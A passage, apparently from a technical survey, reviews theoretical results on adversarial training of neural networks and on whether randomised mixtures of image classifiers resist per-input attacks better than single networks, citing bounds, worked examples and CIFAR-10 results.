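If the losses are convex in the parameters, gradient descent has low regret even against this attacker. The learner takes one step per attack, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the gradient of $\ell_t$ at $\theta_t$. This is standard adversarial training, except that each step uses all the images instead of a batch. For any fixed $\theta^*$,

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2=\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

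A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so $\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta^*)\le g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)$. The proof uses convexity only here. Adding up the rounds cancels all the squared distances except the first and last, which leaves

$$R_T\le\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta G^2T}{2},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and $G$ is an upper limit on the gradient's length. The best step size makes the average regret $DG/\sqrt T$, so reaching an excess loss of $\epsilon$ takes $D^2G^2/\epsilon^2$ steps. The loss need not be concave in the perturbation, because the attacker has no regret to control.

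### Very wide networks are nearly linear in their weights

Although a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, cross-entropy is convex in the network's output scores, so the loss would be convex in the weights if the scores were a linear function of them. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used the fact that this is nearly true for very wide networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, extended the argument to the two-layer network

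$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\max(0,\;w_r\cdot x+b_r).$$

Training changes only the hidden weights $w_r$, and each output weight $a_r$ stays at $m^{-1/3}$ or $-m^{-1/3}$. A hidden unit is active on an input when $w_r\cdot x+b_r$ is positive. If the same units stayed active throughout training, the output would be a linear function of the $w_r$ plus a constant.

At initialization, the values $w_r\cdot x+b_r$ are typically of size $1/\sqrt m$. If each $w_r$ moves by at most $R/m^{2/3}$, only units whose values started within that distance of zero can switch on or off, and they make up a share of order $R/m^{1/6}$. Zhang and colleagues show that the outputs of the network and a linear version of it then differ by at most order $R^2/m^{1/6}$ on every input the attacker could choose.

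Such tiny movements can still change the output because there are so many units. Together, $m$ units with output weights of size $m^{-1/3}$ can change it by up to $m\cdot m^{-1/3}\cdot R/m^{2/3}=R$. Halving the approximation error requires 64 times as many units. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with $R=2$ requires about four billion units.

The proof for convex losses still holds with this small error added. Since $D^2$ is of order $R^2/m^{1/3}$ and $G^2$ is at most $m^{1/3}$, the width $m$ cancels in their product, and the number of steps is of order $R^2/\epsilon^2$.

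### How wide the networks must be

Gao and colleagues' main theorem covers ReLU networks with $H$ layers. After each gradient step, the algorithm projects the weights back into a small region around their starting values, whose size depends on $R$. If the width is at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\epsilon^7$ and also at least of order $d^2$, where $d$ is the input dimension, then about $R^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ steps are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest robust loss in that region. For two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, the projection is unnecessary and a width of order $R^4/\epsilon^2$ is enough.

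The lowest robust loss in the region could still be high. Gao and colleagues therefore assume that the infinitely wide linear version can fit every allowed alteration of every training image. They can drop this assumption for one activation function, the squared ReLU, but the required width then grows like $1/\epsilon^{d+1}$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels ($d=3072$) and $\epsilon=0.1$, the width is $10^{3073}$, ignoring constant factors.

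Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the training inputs are well separated. Each input has length 1, any two are at least $\delta$ apart, the attacker can move each by at most $\rho$, and $\gamma=\delta(\delta-2\rho)$ is positive. They then construct a robust function,

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where the polynomial $q$ is close to 1 if $x$ is an altered version of $x_i$ and close to 0 if it is an altered version of another training input. A sufficiently wide network near its starting weights can imitate $f^*$. The required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, and the number of steps is polynomial in $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$.

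These polynomials are still enormous. For random inputs, Zhang and colleagues give $\delta$ as about 1.22, and they regard $\rho=0.05$ as large for practice. These values give $\gamma\approx1.38$. With 50,000 images and $\epsilon=0.1$, $q$ can have a degree of almost 300 in the proof, and the width used there exceeds $10^{1000}$.

Fitting data robustly requires more capacity than fitting it ordinarily. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Some networks with a VC dimension of order $n\ln n$ can fit any $n$ inputs, but a family that can robustly fit any $n$ well-separated inputs needs a VC dimension of at least order $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

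### The bounds concern the attack used in training

Neither theorem requires the attacker to find the worst perturbation. With a weaker attack $\mathcal A$, the derivation goes through with the loss under that attack, $L_{\mathcal A}$, on the left:

$$\min_t L_{\mathcal A}(\theta_t)\ \le\ \min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}.$$

This guarantee is much weaker, because it holds even for an "attack" that leaves every image unchanged. In that case, the theorem shows only that ordinary training fits the unaltered images. If the attack's loss is within $\kappa$ of the worst case for every network in the run, the true robust loss can exceed the bound by up to $\kappa$.

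The theorems bound a loss, which in some cases also bounds the error rate. If the labels are −1 and 1 and the loss is $|f(x)-y|$, which Zhang and colleagues allow, every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1. A loss of $\epsilon$ then means an error rate of at most $\epsilon$, but only on the training images and under the training attack.

### Staying close to the start can prevent robustness

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proved that some two-layer networks cannot be robust if their weights stay near their initial values, however they are trained. The initial weights have variance 1, the output is a sum over the $m$ hidden units divided by $\sqrt m$, and each unit's weight vector stays within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of its initial value. With high probability, every such network has a robust error rate of at least 90% on inputs of length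 1, against changes of length about $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. A single gradient step is enough to find these changes.

The cause is the random function with which training begins. Its output is moderate in size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length about $\sqrt d$, so changing the input by a length of $1/\sqrt d$ can reverse the output's sign. Training can shift the output by at most $C_0$ and does not remove the large gradient.

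Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption of a robust function may therefore be false. They see no contradiction between the theorems, because Gao and colleagues prove only that training does nearly as well as the best network in the region. Zhang and colleagues' construction avoids the problem because its output weights have size $m^{-1/3}$. This makes the initial function almost zero, but training can still change the output by $R$, which may be large.

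The negative result requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. If the constant is 1, no width qualifies until $d$ reaches about three million. The experiments suggest that the effect also occurs at ordinary sizes, since robust accuracy dropped sharply for input changes of about $1/\sqrt d$ and rose when the weights could move further.

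### Two-layer networks of any width

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) does not assume near-linearity, but it assumes much simpler data. A linear rule separates the two classes, labelled −1 and 1, so that some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y\,v\cdot x\ge\gamma$ for every example. The attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most $\nu$, where $\nu<\gamma$. The hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

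Mianjy and Arora proved that PGD finds a nearly optimal attack whenever some allowed change to the input makes the network wrong by a sufficient margin, provided the attacker uses a different loss from the classifier. The classifier trains on cross-entropy, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$ with $z=y\,f(x)$, while the attacker maximises a reflected version, $-\ln(1+e^{z})$. Both losses fall as $z$ rises, so the worst perturbation is the same, but their gradients differ. At $z=5$, where the network is confidently right, the slope has size 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss. PGD steps are proportional to the gradient, so they barely move under cross-entropy but make good progress under the reflected loss, which made the proof possible.

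Their proof for training resembles the classical analysis of the perceptron, an early linear classifier:

1. Each training step increases the alignment between the hidden weights and a fixed robust solution by at least a multiple of $(\gamma-\nu)s_t$, where $s_t$ is the size of the cross-entropy slope on the attacked example.
2. The length of the weight vector grows only like $\sqrt t$.
3. The alignment cannot exceed this length, so the sum of the $s_t$ over $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt T$, and their average tends to zero.
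4. Every wrong answer has $s_t\ge1/2$, so errors must become rare.

The argument works at any width. In the linear case, $\alpha=1$, if inputs have length at most $B$, then

$$T\le\frac{128(B+\nu)^2}{(\gamma-\nu)^2\epsilon^2}$$

steps produce a network with an expected robust error rate of at most $2\epsilon$. Each step uses a new example, so the bound covers unseen data. With $B=1$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $\nu=0.1$, guaranteeing a 10% error rate takes about 6.2 million steps. With $\nu=0.19$, it takes about 725 million.

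For non-linear networks, the guarantee covers only attacks that make the network wrong by a margin of at least $\beta$, measured with the hidden weights scaled to length 1. The trainer can make $\beta$ as small as desired by shrinking the output weights, but the proof does not cover $\beta=0$, because PGD could take arbitrarily long to find an attack that barely succeeds.

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not require a neural network. Adversarial training may not be necessary either. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) points to a linear setting where standard and adversarial training converge to the same robust classifier.

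The two-class experiments used images of handwritten zeros and ones, changed by a Euclidean distance of up to 2. Against an ordinarily trained network, PGD caused an error rate of 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss. FGSM caused an error rate of 23.6% with either loss, because reflection leaves the gradient's sign unchanged. Under the reflected PGD attack, networks adversarially trained with cross-entropy attacks had an error rate of 3.4%, compared with 0.8% for those trained with reflected attacks.

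On CIFAR-10, where the attacker targeted the most likely wrong class, reflection made almost no difference. With 16 attack steps in training, robust accuracy was 48.8% with reflection and 48.9% without. Training with only two attack steps gave a robust accuracy of about 20%, which is evidence against Mianjy and Arora's inference from the digit experiments that adversarial training does not need a strong attack.

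### Optimal adversarial test error

In *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, Li and Telgarsky (2023) drop the separation assumptions and allow noisy labels. They prove that adversarial training of a two-layer ReLU network can bring the robust loss on new data arbitrarily close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. They first show that gradient descent does nearly as well on the training data as any reference network near the starting weights. They then use a generalisation bound to extend this comparison to new data, and show that some reference network comes close to the best possible classifier.

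Training must stop once the weights have moved a set distance, and the trainer keeps the network with the lowest robust training loss. The number of training examples, $n$, has to grow with the attack size times the width, which favours narrow networks. For example, a width of $\sqrt n$, or about 224 units for 50,000 examples, works in the limit. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires a width of at least order $n^8$, or about $4\times10^{37}$ units.

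This theorem assumes an idealised attacker that finds the exact worst perturbation of every training example at every step. Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient algorithm that does this. They leave open whether training with PGD could give a similar guarantee, even one limited to PGD attacks.

The bound applies to the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, and a classifier with nearly optimal loss can still have an error rate far above the best possible. Suppose the inputs are −1 and +1, each input is equally likely to have either label, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error rate of 50%, the best possible. A classifier that outputs 0.001 at +1 and −0.001 at −1 has almost the lowest possible loss, but its robust error rate is 100%, because the attacker can always choose the input that it gets wrong.

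Moving the decision threshold from 0 to 0.002 makes the answer constant and fixes the problem. Li and Telgarsky prove that, in general, the robust error rate at the best threshold exceeds the optimum by at most about $1.22\sqrt{E}$, where $E$ is the excess robust loss. An excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to about 12 percentage points.

### The distance from practice

| Source | Network | Main condition | Quantity bounded | Data |
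|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Deep, extremely wide | A robust network exists near the start | Loss under the training attack | Training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two-layer, extremely wide | Well-separated inputs | Loss under the training attack | Training |
| Mianjy and Arora | Two-layer, any width | Linear margin larger than the attack | Errors by a margin of at least $\beta$ | New |
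| Li and Telgarsky | Two-layer, near its start | Exact attacks and early stopping | Robust logistic loss | New |

None of these theorems covers a deep network of ordinary width that is trained against PGD attacks on natural images and whose weights move far from their starting values. Li and Li come closer in one respect, because they analyze how a small two-layer convolutional network learns features without treating the network as nearly linear. Each of their artificial images has a few patches with a strong robust feature and many with a weak non-robust one. They prove that the network mainly learns the non-robust features under standard training, while adversarial training with a one-step attack suppresses those features and strengthens the robust ones. The result depends on this data model, in which the weak features are numerous enough to dominate standard training.

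More recent work suggests that longer training does not always fix poor robustness. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang proved in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training with weights that stay near their starting values eventually makes networks less robust. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) considers ordinary gradient descent in a setting where it does converge to a robust solution. After $t$ steps, the gap to the best margin is almost always of order $1/\ln t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

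## Does randomising over classifiers help against an attacker who tailors each input?

Chen and colleagues' mixtures defend against an attacker who picks one corruption for the whole dataset. The previous section's theorems about an attacker who alters each image separately cover only single networks. Whether a mixture does better against this second attacker depends on what the attacker knows and on which deterministic classifiers the trainer could use instead.

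### The draw must stay hidden

Let $\mu$ be a distribution over networks $\theta$, with a fresh draw for each prediction. The attacker knows $\mu$, the input $x$ and its label $y$, but must choose the altered input $x'$ before the draw. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, define the robust risk of the randomised classifier as

$$R(\mu)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\theta,x',y)\Big],$$

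where $x'$ ranges over the perturbation set of $x$. If $\ell$ is the 0/1 error, the quantity in brackets is the highest probability of a wrong answer that any one alteration can cause.

An attacker who sees the draw can choose a different alteration for each network. The risk is then $\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}[R(\theta)]$, the average of the networks' own robust risks. This average cannot be lower than the risk of the most robust network, so mixing can do better than always using that network only if the attacker cannot see the draw.

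### An example with three points

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the advantage of randomising with data on a line. Half of the data lies at 0 with label −1, and a quarter lies at each of −1 and 1 with label +1. The attacker can move each point by at most 1. Classifier $f_1$ outputs +1 to the left of −1/2, and $f_2$ outputs +1 to the right of 1/2. Each outputs −1 everywhere else.

The attacker can make $f_1$ wrong on every point by moving the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0, because $f_1$ already misclassifies the points at 1. By symmetry, $f_2$ also has a robust risk of 1. Against an even mixture, the attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers output −1. But it can move a point at 0 only to −1, where it is misclassified by $f_1$ alone, or to 1, where it is misclassified by $f_2$ alone.

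| Classifier | Worst error probability at 0 | Worst error probability at −1 and 1 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ or $f_2$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Always −1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the attacker moved every point at 0 to 1, the classifier could switch to $f_1$ and lower its risk to 1/2. An attacker who moves half of them each way prevents this, because $f_1$, $f_2$ and every mixture of the two then have a risk of 3/4. The even mixture and this attack therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

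The equilibrium exists only because the choice is limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$. A classifier that always outputs −1 has a robust risk of 1/2 (last row of the table). No classifier, randomised or deterministic, can do better, because the attacker can move every outer point to 0 and leave the others there, making the two labels equally common at 0. Mixing $f_1$ and $f_2$ improves on using either alone, but the best classifier for the data is deterministic.

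### How much a mixture can gain

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give an exact formula for the gain in error rate:

$$R(\mu)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu}[R(\theta)]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)}[\pi(x,y)].$$

The matching penny gap $\pi$ is the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool with a separate alteration for each network, minus the largest share that a single alteration can fool. In the three-point example, the gap at 0 is $1-1/2=1/2$. Half of the data lies there, so the mixture's risk is $1-1/2\cdot 1/2=3/4$.

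A mixture therefore beats the best network in its class exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average robust risk and the best network's robust risk. Adding a weak network helps only if it increases the average gap by more than it increases the average robust risk.

Randomising over networks gives a lower robust risk than the networks' average only if, on some inputs, the attacker can fool several of them but needs different alterations. Suppose the attacker can fool one network on 40% of images and another on a different 40%. An even mixture is then fooled half the time on 80% of images, so its robust risk is 40%, the same as either network's. Voting, by contrast, works best when the networks fail on different images.

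In artificial cases, randomising can reduce robust risk from 1 to 0, the largest possible gain. Suppose there is a single input at the centre of a ball of allowed perturbations, and each linear classifier has a boundary that touches the ball at one point. Each classifier alone has a robust risk of 1, because the attacker can move the input to that point. A mixture spread evenly over all directions has a robust risk of 0, because each alteration fools at most one of infinitely many classifiers. But randomising gives no gain when the classifiers' boundaries are parallel, because an alteration that crosses the farthest boundary within reach also crosses the nearer ones.

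### When attacks have a cost

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, make a stronger case for mixtures, using an attacker who is penalised for changing inputs. The penalty is a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, multiplied by either the share of inputs changed or the average distance they are moved. There are two classes, and inputs from either can occur anywhere in the input space. The classifier can be the sign of any continuous function, and the attacker follows a deterministic rule.

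Under these conditions, the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker moves only correctly classified inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the classifier's boundary, pushing them across it. This leaves only negative examples in a strip on the positive side, so the classifier's best response is to label that strip negative. Likewise, its best response is to label the strip on the other side positive. Once the classifier makes these changes, the original attack is no longer the best one. If attacks carry no penalty, a pure equilibrium can exist, as it does in Balcan and colleagues' linear game.

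Pinot and colleagues then prove that, for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, a mixture can do better. Let $h_2$ be the best response to the best attack on $h_1$. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $a$ and $h_2$ otherwise. If the attacker incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per changed input, the mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ for every $a$ between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1. They prove a similar result for a penalty based on how far the attacker moves each input.

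The table shows why, using $\lambda=0.3$ and $a=0.8$. Each entry is the attacker's gain on one input, minus the penalty if it attacks. "Near" means within $\varepsilon$ of $h_1$'s boundary.

| Input | $h_1$ alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ right, near | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $h_1$ wrong, near | 1 | 0.8 |
| $h_1$ right, farther away | 0 | 0 |
| $h_1$ wrong, farther away | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, pushing the input across the boundary now fools only $h_1$, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 and incurs a penalty of 0.3. In the second row, $h_2$ classifies the input correctly, and an attack that fooled both classifiers would leave the attacker only 0.7 after the penalty. In the third row, the attacker could move some inputs to places where $h_2$ is wrong, but the success probability of 0.2 is smaller than the penalty.

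The result depends on the penalty for attacking. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $a$ must approach 1 and the mixture becomes $h_1$ itself. The theorem therefore establishes no advantage for the mixture under the usual robust risk, where attacks carry no penalty. It also gives no lower bound on the improvement, so deterministic classifiers might still come arbitrarily close to the best mixture.

### An equilibrium when both players randomise

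Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both players may randomise. Meunier and colleagues answered this for free attacks by treating the attacker's choice as a new data distribution $Q$. The attacker can turn the original distribution $P$ into $Q$ by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label, and it may split the probability at one input among several altered inputs. Formally, some joint distribution of original and altered examples must have $P$ and $Q$ as its marginals and pair only examples that have the same label and lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Splitting doesn't help the attacker against a known $\mu$, because moving all the probability at an input to the worst altered input does at least as much harm.

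Letting the attacker split the probability at each input makes the set of reachable distributions convex. If one plan produces $Q_1$ and another produces $Q_2$, the attacker can apply the first to a share $t$ of the probability at each input and the second to the rest. This produces $tQ_1+(1-t)Q_2$ and moves no probability farther than $\varepsilon$.

The set is also compact, which here means that every sequence of reachable distributions has a subsequence that converges to a reachable one. A convergent subsequence exists because probability cannot move arbitrarily far away. If a bounded region holds 99% of $P$, the same region enlarged by $\varepsilon$ holds at least 99% of every reachable $Q$. The limit is reachable because distances of at most $\varepsilon$ remain at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit.

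Since the expected loss is linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$, a minimax theorem by Fan gives strong duality:

$$\inf_\mu\ \max_Q\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\;=\;\max_Q\ \inf_\mu\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\,\ell(\theta,x,y).$$

An attacker who must commit to $Q$ before seeing the classifier can thus force the same risk as one who already knows $\mu$. The loss may be non-convex in the network's parameters, but it must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. With two classes and continuous activation functions, the 0/1 error meets these conditions if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

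The attacker always has an optimal $Q$, but the classifier may have no optimal $\mu$, for example because cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow without limit. Then only approximate equilibria exist, in which the classifier's risk is within any chosen $\delta>0$ of the optimum. An exact equilibrium exists if the set of networks is finite, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in them. A capped cross-entropy meets the second condition when the weights are bounded, but the 0/1 error generally doesn't, because it can jump up when a score reaches zero.

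Even when strong duality holds, the best mixture may be no better than the best single network. Meunier and colleagues prove that the two are equally good if the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex. With two classes more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a deterministic nearest-neighbour classifier already has a robust risk of zero.

### Two classes: a deterministic vote is enough

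With cross-entropy loss, an averaged ensemble can replace the random draw here too, because by Jensen's inequality its loss at every altered input is no higher than the expected loss of the random draw. Randomisation can therefore outperform the ensemble only in error rate.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved in 2023 that, with two classes, a deterministic classifier can also match the mixture's error rate. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mixture assigns $x$ to class 1. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that assigns $x$ to class 1 when $h(x)>t$ and to class 0 otherwise.

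For an input of class 0, let $s$ be the highest value of $h$ that the attacker can reach. The mixture's worst error probability on this input is $s$. The attacker can fool the threshold classifier if $t<s$, which holds for a share $s$ of all thresholds. For class 1, the same argument uses the lowest value of $h$. For a mixture of finitely many networks, the average robust risk over all thresholds therefore equals the mixture's robust risk, so at least one threshold classifier has a robust risk no higher than the mixture's.

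In the three-point example, thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with a robust risk of 1. Higher thresholds give the classifier that always answers −1, with a risk of 1/2. The average of these risks is 3/4, which is also the mixture's risk.

For $M$ equally weighted networks, there are only $M$ classifiers to compare, one for each threshold $k$ from 1 to $M$. Each predicts class 1 if at least $k$ networks do. The best threshold may not correspond to a majority vote. This argument does not extend to an attacker who picks one corruption for the whole dataset, because a threshold that works well for one corruption may work badly for another.

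Randomising over a class of two-class classifiers therefore gains nothing if the class already contains these voting rules. The class contains them if, for any two of its members, it also contains the classifier that outputs 1 when either does and the one that outputs 1 when both do. The set of all classifiers has this property. The set of linear classifiers doesn't, and networks with a fixed architecture generally don't either, since one network may be too small to reproduce a vote of several.

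### Three or more classes: randomness can be necessary

With more classes, a mixture can beat every deterministic classifier. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five equally likely points in a ring, each from a different class. Each point's perturbation set overlaps those of its two neighbours, and no three sets share a point. A deterministic classifier must pick one class in each overlap, so it can protect at most two of the five points and has a robust risk of at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can pick each of the two classes in an overlap with probability 1/2, which gives a robust risk of 1/2.

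The difference can be much larger. Suppose $K$ points of different classes lie at distance 1 from the origin, one along each coordinate axis, and the attacker can move each by a Euclidean distance of up to $1/\sqrt2$. Every two perturbation sets then touch, but no three share a point. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the $K$ points, so with 100 classes its best robust risk is 0.99. A randomised classifier can achieve 0.5 however many classes there are.

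For any finite set of points, finding the best deterministic classifier is a set-packing problem. If an attacker can turn a group of points from different classes into the same input, the classifier can protect at most one of them. A randomised classifier gives each point a probability of being classified correctly, and these probabilities can sum to at most 1 within each such group. A linear program can find the best probabilities.

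This formulation also shows when randomness cannot help. Two points conflict if they have different classes and their perturbation sets overlap. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that a difference requires at least one of these patterns:

- A group of points in which every pair conflicts, although no single altered input is within reach of them all.
- An odd ring of five or more points in which only neighbours conflict, or the complementary pattern, in which only non-neighbours conflict.

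Limits on the change to each pixel rule out the first pattern, because if every two boxes in a group overlap, all the boxes share a common point. The second pattern remains possible, and with suitable artificial data the difference can come arbitrarily close to 1/2.

Ordinary photographs probably contain few such patterns. Under a perturbation limit of 8/255, two images conflict only if they differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel, which should be rare for images of different classes. If no images conflict, some deterministic classifier has a robust risk of zero on the dataset. In that case, the high robust error rates of trained networks come from the networks and their training, and a mixture may help by compensating for their flaws.

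### The practical trade-offs

A random draw runs one network per prediction, while the voting rule runs all $M$. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness another way, by drawing several copies of the classifier in advance and always using their majority vote. The number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. For the three-level pixel changes considered earlier, that logarithm is about 3,375, so the guarantee could require thousands of copies.

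Randomisation can also help when people alter their own data to get a favourable decision, such as loan approval. This is not a zero-sum game, because qualified applicants and the lender both want approval. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that an even mixture of two classifiers beats the best deterministic classifier in the same class under a condition much like the one for the matching penny gap. In one artificial example with parabolic decision boundaries, the mixture reduced the error rate from 43% to 34%.

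On three real datasets, mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when altering the data was neither very easy nor very hard, and adding more trees helped little. Keeping a single classifier secret could work even better at first, but this advantage disappeared once applicants pooled a few observations. Pooling did not erase the mixtures' advantage, because applicants already knew the distribution over trees.

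Robust risk counts only one attempt per input, so it can understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If an altered image fools the mixture with probability 1/2 and each attempt triggers a new draw of the classifier, at least one of five attempts will succeed with probability about 97%.

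## How are mixtures of networks trained, and how well do they resist attack?

An equilibrium mixture exists under mild conditions, but the proof gives no practical way to find one. Researchers have proposed several ways to train mixtures of networks, and most reported that their mixtures were more robust than a single network. The largest of these gains disappeared in later tests with stronger attacks. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments below, the attacker can change each pixel by up to about 8/255.

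### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem, which mixes a classifier with the best response to its attacker, into a procedure called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT):

1. Train a network $h_1$ by standard adversarial training, with 20 PGD steps per attack.
2. Use PGD to make an altered copy of the training set that is aimed at $h_1$.
3. Train a second network $h_2$ on the altered copy by ordinary training.
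4. For each prediction, draw $h_2$ with probability $a$ and $h_1$ otherwise.

The main results use $a = 0.2$, found by grid search. The attack used 100 PGD steps on the weighted average of the two networks' losses. On CIFAR-10, the mixture's robust accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100 it was 40%, compared with 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by two or three points.

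The CIFAR-10 figure is too high, because an attacker could ignore $h_2$ and attack only $h_1$. If $h_1$ is as robust as the single network, it is right on 42% of images under this attack. Even if $h_2$ were right on all the altered images, the mixture's accuracy would be $0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%$, or 53.6%. The attack on the mixture must therefore have missed alterations that an attack on $h_1$ alone would find.

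The true figure is probably lower still, because $h_2$ never trained against attacks on itself. Ordinarily trained networks in the same experiments had a robust accuracy of zero. Suppose the attacker can fool $h_2$ on every image and $h_1$ on all but a share $A$ of them. Where the attacker can fool $h_1$, doing so leaves an accuracy of at most $a$. Elsewhere, fooling $h_2$ leaves $1-a$. For $a$ up to 1/2, the mixture's robust accuracy is then at most

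$$a(1-A)+(1-a)A=A+a(1-2A),$$

and it reaches this limit only if no single alteration fools both networks. With $A=0.42$ and $a=0.2$, the limit is 45.2%, a gain of about 3 points instead of 13. If $h_1$ is already right on more than half the attacked images, adding such an $h_2$ makes the classifier less robust.

### Choosing weights for fixed networks

Meunier and colleagues started with a simpler problem, in which the $L$ networks are already trained and only their probabilities $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_L$ are open. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss of network $k$. The quantity to minimise is

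$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\sum_{k=1}^L\lambda_k\,\ell_k(x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

For any fixed set of alterations, this is linear in the weights, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The networks themselves can be as non-convex as they like, because their parameters do not change. Each round of the "oracle algorithm" has three steps:

1. An attack oracle alters every image to raise the mixture's weighted loss as much as possible.
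2. The trainer measures each network's average loss on the altered images.
3. Each network's weight falls by $\eta$ times its loss, and a projection restores non-negative weights that sum to 1.

Here the classifier runs a no-regret rule and the attacker gives best responses. If no loss exceeds $M$ and the oracle's error changes no network's measured loss by more than $\delta$, the best weights found in $T$ rounds have a robust loss within

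$$2\delta+\frac{2M\sqrt L}{\sqrt T}$$

of the lowest possible for those networks. For four networks and $M=1$, getting the second term down to 0.05 takes 6,400 rounds. The proof overestimates how far the starting weights can be from the best ones. Starting from equal weights with half the step size gives $2\delta+M\sqrt{L/T}$, which takes 1,600 rounds. Hedge would need only about 280.

The oracle is the harder requirement, because Meunier and colleagues show that attacking a mixture is NP-hard even when its members are linear. Suppose the input is at the origin and classifier $k$ is wrong when $\theta_k\cdot\delta\le0$. The attacker wants a $\delta$ that satisfies as many of these inequalities as possible. If we treat the vectors $\theta_k$ as data points and $\delta$ as the weights of a linear classifier, this is the problem of fitting that classifier with the fewest errors, which is known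 to be NP-hard.

### Smoothing the attacker

Their other algorithm avoids the oracle by letting the attacker spread its choice over many alterations. The attacker pays a penalty of $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its distribution and the uniform one. Its best penalised loss on an image then has a formula,

$$\alpha\,\ln\,\mathbb E_{\delta}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_k\lambda_k\,\ell_k(x+\delta,y)\Big)\Big],$$

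where $\delta$ is uniform over the perturbation set. The formula gives a soft maximum. If there are two possible alterations with losses of 1 and 0.5, it gives 0.78 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.93 for $\alpha=0.1$. The result is smooth as well as convex in the weights, so accelerated gradient descent reduces the optimisation error at a rate of $1/T^2$.

The expectation is hard to estimate from randomly sampled alterations. With $m$ samples per image, the error bound is of order $Me^{M/\alpha}\sqrt{\ln L/m}$. For ten networks, $M=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, an error bound of 0.1 requires about $10^{11}$ samples per image, ignoring constants. In a two-dimensional test with ten random linear classifiers, though, 1,000 samples per point were enough. The centres of the two classes were 3 apart, and the best mixture beat the best single classifier once the attacker could move points by more than 2. For images,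 Meunier and colleagues set $\alpha=0.001$ and replaced the random samples with short PGD runs from five starting points, which the error bound does not cover.

### Training the networks together with their weights

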